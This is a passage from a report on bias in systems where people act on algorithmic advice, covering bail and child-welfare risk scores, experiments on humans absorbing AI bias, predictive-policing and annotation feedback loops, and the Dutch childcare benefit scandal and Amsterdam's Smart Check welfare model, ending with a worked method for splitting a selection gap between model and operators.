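The "tool alone" is a hypothetical policy, because the county never let the score make every decision. The study compares that policy with the decisions of screeners who had the tool, so it does not show that introducing the tool made decisions more equal. A smaller selection-rate gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. Narrowing the gap harmed any black children who needed protection but whom screeners left out. However, if the records behind the scores overstated the risk to black children, the screeners were correcting label bias. Telling these possibilities apart would require a measure of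 harm to children that does not depend on who reports or investigates families.

### Why some operators widen gaps and others narrow them

None of these studies varied the operators' information, training and incentives separately, so comparisons between them can only suggest why the results differ.

A plausible reason is that the operators had different information. A child-welfare screener hears what the caller is alleging and can look up the family's history, which may reveal that a score makes no sense. Green and Chen's participants knew only race and gender beyond what the tool used, so they were unlikely to improve its predictions by departing from them. Bail judges fall somewhere in between. They may know details that the checklist omits, but they often decide within minutes, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not use what they knew to improve on the algorithm.

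The effect of training is less clear. The Allegheny screeners knew enough about their tool to describe its weaknesses, and the Dutch civil servants had recently learned how an algorithm could discriminate. But both groups also had relevant professional experience, so the effect of knowing about algorithms can't be separated from the effect of knowing the job. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professional experience did not stop human resources and banking staff from following a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

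Financial incentives alone do not seem to prevent unequal treatment. Green and Chen paid participants for accuracy, using a formula under which they earned most by reporting their true estimates, but participants still accepted unfavourable scores more readily for black defendants.

The consequences of different mistakes may matter more to real judges. McKay describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can observe whether he would have come to court if she had released him, but everyone could have seen the mistake if he had then committed a crime. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh when in doubt, and if they feel more doubt about black defendants, this will turn a small prejudice into a larger difference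 in decisions.

A lenient recommendation can reduce that pressure because the judge can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Albright interprets the increase in lenient bail this way because judges already had access to the risk levels.

Screeners in Allegheny County face the opposite problem when a score is high. If they override it and the child comes to harm, the record will show that they ignored a warning. They overrode some high scores anyway, so fear of blame does not always decide what operators do. Needing a supervisor's approval might have made overriding easier by spreading responsibility, though the county's data cannot show whether screeners would have been more cautious without it.

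## How biased advice changes people and returns to the data

The judges and screeners in the previous section saw a score when they made their decisions. People who work with a biased model for long enough may also begin to make its mistakes without seeing its scores, and an organisation may train its next model on records of decisions made with the current one. Psychologists have tested the effect on people in experiments, but the evidence on retraining comes mainly from mathematics and simulation.

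### How a model exaggerated a slight human bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

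The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The model classified 65% of the arrays as "more sad", so a bias of 3 percentage points in the labels became one of 15 points in the model.

The model exaggerated the bias because the labels were unreliable. Participants found the task hard, and only 63% of their answers were correct. When labels contain a lot of random error, a model can match more of them by leaning towards the more common answer. Suppose the labels are unrelated to the faces, and 53% of them are "more sad". A model that gives that answer at random 53% of the time will match about 50% of the labels, but one that always gives it will match 53%.

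Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels with a 3-point bias, after which it called every array "more sad". When they added the same bias to otherwise accurate labels, the model's bias stayed at 3 points. Random error in data such as staff appraisals can therefore do harm even if it favours nobody, because a model trained on the appraisals may exaggerate any bias they also contain. The exaggeration arises when the model has to give a single answer. A predicted probability of 53% for "more sad" would describe the random labels accurately, but with a cut-off at 50% the model would answer "more sad" every time.

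### What people learned from the model

Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 arrays and then with the model for 300. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed it 33% of the time.

Their first answers are more revealing because they gave them before seeing the model's answer for that array. Working alone, people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the model, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and the figure rose steadily.

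The researchers repeated the experiment using other people's answers instead of the model's, and also misled some participants about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 51% | 61% |
| Model | Another person | 51% | 55% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% |
| People | Another person | 51% on average, with no significant change | |

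Both the answers and the "AI" label contributed to the shift. Because the human partners were less biased than the model, answering "more sad" 55% of the time, the comparison doesn't show that people would resist an equally biased human partner.

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they observed only one round of the loop because they did not train a second model on the new participants' answers. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on how much each model amplifies it and how much of the model's bias people absorb. Here the model multiplied the original 3-point bias by five, and people absorbed about 42% of the result, or 6.4 points. A second model would therefore have started with labels about twice as biased as the first model's. If the original labels had been accurate apart from the 3-point bias, the model would have passed on only those 3 points. If people again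 absorbed 42%, they would have ended up with a bias of little more than 1 point. By this rough calculation, a loop can also reduce a bias.

People can also learn from an accurate model. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and one whose errors were equally large but random. Again, participants answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. Their own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high when they worked with the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which people worked with only one algorithm for longer. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm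 had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

A third experiment tested the effect of pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Fifty participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before viewing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase. Because the control pictures contained no people, the experiment can't show whether AI images have more influence than ordinary photographs of white male managers would. Text may have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write also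 shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

### Mistakes that continue after the AI is switched off

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes once they work alone. Participants imagined being clinicians and diagnosed a fictional disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The simulated AI diagnosed 50 of 60 samples correctly and misdiagnosed the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

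In an experiment with 199 people, participants who used the AI misdiagnosed 35% of those ten samples, compared with 6% for participants without it. Both groups then diagnosed 25 more samples alone. On samples of the same kind, people who had used the AI misdiagnosed 18%, compared with 5% for the others. They also repeated the AI's error more often on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct diagnosis, classifying 58% of them in the direction of that error, compared with 43% in the other group.

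Practicing first without the AI did not protect participants from its influence. In a further experiment, one group worked alone first and misdiagnosed 7% of the critical samples, but its error rate rose to 37% once it began using the AI. The group that started with the AI misdiagnosed 37% of these samples, and still misdiagnosed 33% when it later worked alone.

### What warnings changed

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three later experiments that used the same task. Participants diagnosed 60 samples, and then everyone diagnosed 25 more without the AI. In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, online participants read either no warning or a general one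 that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

The table gives error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
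| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups always did better than the unwarned ones, but only the second experiment gives clear statistical support for a lasting benefit. In the first, the "20% wrong" message significantly reduced errors only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase, and only compared with giving no accuracy figure. Once the AI was turned off, the three groups did not differ significantly. The abstract nevertheless concludes that emphasising the risk of error made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

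In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it helped afterwards, because the warned group was no longer significantly worse than a group that had never used the AI, while the unwarned group was. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of the no-AI group. In the first two experiments, the warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified the ambiguous samples.

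Participants could diagnose most samples correctly without help, so the AI could do little to improve their accuracy. This also means that if the warnings made people reject good advice, the effect would barely be detectable here. In the third experiment, warned participants with the AI made about 3.8 errors in the first 60 samples, while those without it made about 1.9. In the flight simulator described earlier, the aid prevented more errors than it introduced.

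People also couldn't tell from the warning which recommendations to distrust. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the AI's users said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed it on many of the samples it got wrong. Vicente and Matute suggest that the AI's coloured "positive" and "negative" labels were easier to notice than the proportions of cells, and that people checked less carefully as they got used to the AI. They add that people may follow advice even in easy tasks because they fear being blamed if they contradict it and are wrong.

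Researchers have measured all these effects only over minutes. The online experiments in 2026 took about 13 or 14 minutes in total, and the test without AI came immediately after the assisted phase. The 2023 article says that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but its experiments did not test anyone days or weeks later. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the bias lasts. A recruiter who uses a biased tool every day might absorb more of its bias than someone in a single short session, or might eventually learn from its mistakes.

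### Patrols that follow their own records

A model's bias can also persist without changing anyone's judgment if the model influences which facts people record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this mathematically for police patrols.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers used to patrol District A more, so the records contain 60 crimes in District A and 40 in District B. Each week the police divide 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to recorded crime. In each district, half the patrols discover a crime, which the police add to the records.

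| Week | Patrols (A / B) | Crimes discovered (A / B) | Total records (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 90 / 60 |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 120 / 80 |
| 3 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 150 / 100 |

District A's share of the records stays at 60%, while the difference in recorded crimes grows from 20 to 50. The police never learn that the districts are equally safe, and each week's discoveries appear to confirm the prediction.

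These figures are averages, and actual results also depend on chance. Ensign and colleagues represent the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The police draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. A few chance draws early on can change the mix permanently. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, District A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%, even though the districts have equal crime.

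Unequal crime rates make the result more extreme. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district will eventually receive nearly all patrols. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in the district they patrol more. If 60% of patrols go to District A, the police would randomly drop 60% of the crimes they discover there and 40% of those they discover in District B.

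| Week | Patrols (A / B) | Crimes discovered (A / B) | Discoveries kept (A / B) | Total records (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 12 / 12 | 72 / 52 |
| 2 | 58 / 42 | 29 / 21 | 12 / 12 | 84 / 64 |
| 3 | 57 / 43 | 28 / 22 | 12 / 12 | 96 / 76 |

The method works because the effect of the patrols cancels out. Let *p* be the share of patrols that go to District A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of discovering a crime on a patrol in each district. The police then add records in the ratio

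*a* × *p* × (1 − *p*) to *b* × (1 − *p*) × *p*,

which is simply *a* to *b*. The old imbalance fades slowly, because the extra 20 records from District A remain in the data. In this example it would take about 36 weeks for District A's share of patrols to fall to 51%.

The researchers also ran simulations with data from Oakland, which Lum and Isaac had used to show how drug arrests misrepresent drug use. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with all of them. With the correction, its share moved towards 57%. Correcting the data that went into PredPol's algorithm also brought its predictions close to the right ratio on average, although they still varied a lot from run to run.

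Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because people can report crimes even when no officer is nearby. If the records gave equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula implies that the busier area would receive about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%. If the areas had equal crime, accurate reports would eventually bring the patrols back to an even split.

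The correction assumes that a patrol's chance of discovering a crime reflects the true crime rate. If officers stop and search people more readily in District A, the correction will remove the effect of the extra patrols but not of the extra searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without this assumption.

### Labels written with a model's help

In the policing loop, a model affects which cases enter the data. A model can also affect the labels if annotators see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators recruited online. One task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three of them chose. Some annotators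 worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4.

Without suggestions, the annotators' majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 assigned. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One theme, that people based their decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. A researcher who relied on the labels made with suggestions would draw a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

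The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better at the task. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. It scored 0.47 against the labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who saw its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. An auditor who saw only the higher score would conclude that the annotators and the model agreed independently.

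The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the AI's suggestions may have improved the labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that AI-influenced labels move towards the AI's view. A model trained on those labels would probably do the same, but they did not train one to test this.

Other loops change who or what appears in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives the example of speech recognition that works less well for non-native speakers. If they stop using it, the developer collects new recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may serve non-native speakers even worse. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research, describes a similar problem with recommendations, where users can respond only to the items a system shows them. If developers add those responses to the training data,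 items the system rarely recommends remain underrepresented. Adding the responses to the test data makes the problem harder to detect.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is some evidence from a real clinic that people absorb a model's patterns. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how Rickard, a clinician at the Canadian children's hospital, worked with a model for hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidneys) and began to anticipate its predictions without seeing them. The hospital's researchers call this "induced belief revision" and say that it benefited clinicians and patients. This is a case study without a comparison group, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it suggests that the learning in the laboratory experiments can also happen at work.

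The evidence for the retraining loop is weaker. The policing results come from equations and simulations, and the labelling experiment stopped before any retraining. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a position paper, argues that bias compounds through model outputs, human decisions and new training data, making each new model more biased than the last. In the hiring experiments it cites, however, people mirrored a moderately biased AI without enlarging its bias, so the growth would have to come from another step. In the callback tests of language models, only the oldest model favoured white candidates, which does not fit a simple pattern of compounding. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because the models differed in much besides their training text.

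To measure the feedback loop in a deployed system, an organisation would have to record which decisions and labels people made after seeing the model's output, and compare them with decisions made without it over several versions of the model. It would also need outcomes for some cases that the model did not select. Ensign and colleagues note that if officers chose at random between two districts with equal crime, the records would eventually show equal crime. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model had ranked low. A child-welfare agency could investigate a random sample of the reports it would otherwise screen out, though it could not ignore high scores at random.

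## Two Dutch welfare systems, stage by stage

Published records cover most of the decision chain for two Dutch welfare systems, from the choice of training data to the effect on applicants. The national tax authority used the first system to decide which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The authority's treatment of parents became a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam built the second system, Smart Check, to screen welfare applications, and tested it for bias before using it.

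### What the childcare model predicted

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on the scheme in 2020. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid parents a provisional amount and reclaimed any excess later.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a "risk classification model" every month on new applications and on changes to existing ones. The model had separate versions for childcare benefit and rent benefit. The finance ministry explained in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) that the model gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring files as they had time for, so a family's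 chance of being checked depended partly on how busy the office was.

The model predicted errors, including honest mistakes about income or childcare hours. A parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded in 2024 that the authority had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

Staff trained the model on applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect. They first used applications that colleagues had checked by hand, and later added some that the model had selected and some chosen at random. The ministry acknowledges that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. If those files went back into the training data as "incorrect", the model learned from the office's mistakes. This would cause label bias if such mistakes were more common for some groups, such as parents who struggled with official letters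 in Dutch.

### How nationality entered

Staff gave the model nationality directly, as the indicator "Dutch nationality: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they included it partly because of a benefits fraud case known as the "Bulgarian fraud", and partly because in their experience people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data.

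In a later letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) disclosed a second route. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own documentation said was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. According to the same letter, lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get an application selected. The people selected differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, and were more often single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

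The nationality indicator became less influential over the years. The ministry attributes this to the model receiving more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The indicator's declining influence is rare evidence about retraining from a system in use, and it does not fit the idea that each round of retraining makes a bias worse. The randomly chosen files may have contributed to the decline. But the weight on one indicator is a poor measure of the model's overall bias, since the age of the citizen number could carry some of the same information.

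Dual nationals with a Dutch passport counted as "yes", so the indicator can't explain why Dutch citizens with foreign roots faced more checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022), the institute found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face supervisory action. Some of that gap must come from other indicators or other ways of selecting people. Low income may be one cause, because the poorest families receive the largest benefits. The authority's fraud blacklist may be another, because being on it raised a parent's risk score.

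### What officials saw and did

The officials who checked a file knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. They therefore had little room for selective adherence, though a name in the file could still affect how strictly they read it. They also could not tell when a file had been flagged for a bad reason.

They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

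The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. That rate depends on what officials counted as an error, so it does not prove that the model was accurate. Until the end of 2019, they could stop and reclaim a family's childcare benefit because some information was missing or because the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

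The benefits office later tested whether officials had been harsher with files the model had selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), its report to parliament, compares 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. For childcare benefit, the comparison files came from a rule that selected people who received large amounts.

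| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office asked for documents | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| Office sent a reminder when the reply was missing or incomplete | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Office telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Official marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
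| Parent later recognised as a victim of the scandal | 146 of 500 (29%) | 145 of 500 (29%) |

The report finds no sign that parents were treated more harshly after the model selected them. The table mostly supports this, except for the marks that sent every later change to an official. Among parents whose benefit had stopped, officials marked 91 of 100 selected by the model and 51 of 100 in the comparison group. These marks seldom led to new requests for evidence.

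The sample can't show whether officials stopped benefits more often after a flag from the model, because the researchers drew equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as "stopped", "reduced" and "unchanged", from both groups. They also did not compare the treatment of Dutch and foreign parents. For rent benefit, they found afterwards that their comparison group was unsuitable, because officials had often checked the same people shortly before.

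### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) claims that racial profiling was "baked into the design" of the system, and the nationality indicator is strong evidence for this. It also claims that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result". The evidence for this causal link is much weaker, because the recovery rules and other methods of selection caused much of the damage.

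Chermaine Leysner, one of the best-known victims, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The model did not start until April 2013, so it can't have caused that demand.

The same office used the same kind of model for childcare and rent benefits, but officials applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to 11.8% of the childcare files the model selected and 0.9% of the rent files. People with this label could lose the right to a personal repayment plan. For some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, which may explain the gap, since childcare debts were often larger. In those cases, people who had made a mistake were labelled because of the size of their debt, whatever the model had predicted.

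About 5,500 of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected were later officially recognized as victims. Since the authorities accused tens of thousands of parents, most victims probably came to their attention in other ways. Staff also picked files by hand, investigated groups of parents together, and passed names to one another. A note from the Dienst Toeslagen (2025), the benefits office, describes spreadsheets of people selected, without the need for a model, because they had Bulgarian nationality or were registered in Bulgaria.

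The count of 5,500 may still understate the model's role. The ministry admitted in 2022 that staff had also used its scores in fraud investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament a few months earlier. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits, but the parliamentary committee concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. So the model unlawfully increased some families' chance of being checked, partly because of their nationality, and harsh rules determined the consequences. No published comparison establishes how many families would have been spared without the model.

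The state was still compensating parents at the end of 2025, according to the February progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

### Smart Check's labels and its test of fairness

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers there read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Officials wanted the model to take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real problems.

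Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model. Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

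They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the labels covered only people already chosen for investigation. Each label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, adds that over half the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

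Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure was also practical, because the city only had to check the people the model flagged. But it makes the gap look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The error-rate gap compares only people who needed no investigation, and among them, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. In the last row, the gap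 runs the other way because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. The percentages imply that about 60% of non-Dutch cases and 47% of Dutch cases were counted as worth investigating. Neither the city nor the journalists could tell how much of that difference was real and how much came from stricter investigators.

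The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers responded with *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants who had not been, and less to the other two groups.

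Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. Counting each of those Western applicants as 1.25 cases and each of those non-Western applicants as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Swapping the weights does the same for the applicants judged not worth investigating. The weighted data then show no overall link between nationality and the label, so a model trained on them is less likely to use other facts as proxies for nationality.

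If investigators had been unfair to non-Western applicants, reweighting offsets the average effect of that unfairness, but it doesn't identify or correct the individual labels they got wrong. If the difference between the groups was real, reweighting makes the model underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

On the 2021–22 applications, the method almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before. The city had corrected only for nationality and had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that such a correction could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without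 anyone noticing.

### What happened in the live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model's entry in the national algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, stated that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry also described the safeguards. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff had training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

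The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because it learned from data in which half the cases were worth investigating, which tends to make a model overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports also suggests that the city set the cut-off too low, and raising it would have reduced the number of flags. It is less clear why the bias changed direction. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test. Overcorrection might explain the result on nationality, but not the one on gender, because the city had not reweighted the data by gender.

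Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. With a rate 22% higher for women, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a less likely explanation. A gap measured over three months is weak evidence of a lasting bias against women, but the city also had no good evidence that the model was fair.

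The project team wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Accounts differ on whether people screened the same applications independently during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register mentions only employees who checked applications after the model had labelled them, and those checks would not provide an independent comparison. The pilot therefore can't show whether caseworkers would have treated the 2023 applicants more fairly.

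### The caseworkers' own bias

Before the pilot, Amsterdam also tested its existing process for bias, which is unusual. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original model's pattern. So the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' bias, even though it had learned from the city's past investigations. Overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, it looked fairer than they did until the pilot.

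The caseworker result depends on investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong. If investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, fewer flags on foreigners would count as mistakes, and caseworkers would seem biased against Dutch people. But the same kind of judgment produced the opposite result for the original model, so investigators' strictness is unlikely to fully explain the caseworker result.

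When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to the process in which it had found these biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

After the pilot, Groot Wassink wrote to the council about how the city tries to prevent bias among its staff. The letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, says that a second person checks every decision on an application, and announces a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would supply the outcomes missing from Smart Check's training data. The city does not record applicants' origin because it doesn't want origin to influence decisions, but this will make it harder to find out whether staff treat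 people of different origins equally.

Unequal treatment by caseworkers came up in the national parliament in 2026, after a report that the treatment of welfare applicants varies within municipalities as well as between them. Aartsen (2026), the minister for work and participation, replied in August that municipalities are responsible for their own procedures and that the law leaves room for individual judgment. Differences between caseworkers are not necessarily bias against a group, but an auditor comparing a model with "the human process" has to measure many caseworkers, because one may be much stricter than the next.

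## Measuring the bias of the whole system

Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and its model for bias separately. Even if both tests had been perfectly reliable, the city could not have determined from them how unequal its decisions would be once caseworkers saw the model's advice. That inequality depends on how caseworkers respond to the advice, and they may respond differently for different groups.

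### Splitting a gap between model and operators

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people from each of two groups apply for jobs. A model recommends some of them, and operators make the final selection.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the model | 400 | 320 |
| Selected from those recommended | 380 (95%) | 272 (85%) |
| Selected from the rest | 30 (5%) | 20 (3%) |
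| Total selected | 410 (41.0%) | 292 (29.2%) |

An auditor who tested only the model would find a selection-rate gap of 8 percentage points and a ratio of 80%, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The final decisions have a gap of 11.8 points and a ratio of 71%, which fails the rule.

To find out how much of the gap comes from the operators, the auditor can calculate what Group B's selection rate would have been if the operators had treated Group B as they treated Group A. They would have selected 95% of the 320 recommended applicants and 5% of the other 680, or 338 people in total, for a rate of 33.8%. The 7.2-point gap that would remain comes from the model. The other 4.6 points, the difference between 33.8% and Group B's actual rate of 29.2%, come from the operators.

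The auditor could also do the reverse and apply Group B's operator rates to Group A. This gives Group A a rate of 35.8%, so the operators account for 5.2 points and the model for 6.6.

The answers differ because a recommendation raises an applicant's chance of selection more in Group A than in Group B. In Group A, the chance rises from 5% to 95%, or 90 points, so the model's 8-point gap becomes 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 points. In Group B, it rises from 3% to 85%, or 82 points, so the same gap becomes 8 × 0.82 = 6.6 points. Neither order is more correct, and averaging the two results would also be a convention.

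The choice is easier if the employer has a particular remedy in mind. If the employer corrects the model so that Group B also gets 400 recommendations, and the operators don't change, the gap will fall by 6.6 points to 5.2. If it persuades the operators to treat both groups as they now treat Group A, the gap will fall by 4.6 points to 7.2. Both forecasts assume that people will respond to new advice as they did to the old.

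### Comparing three arms

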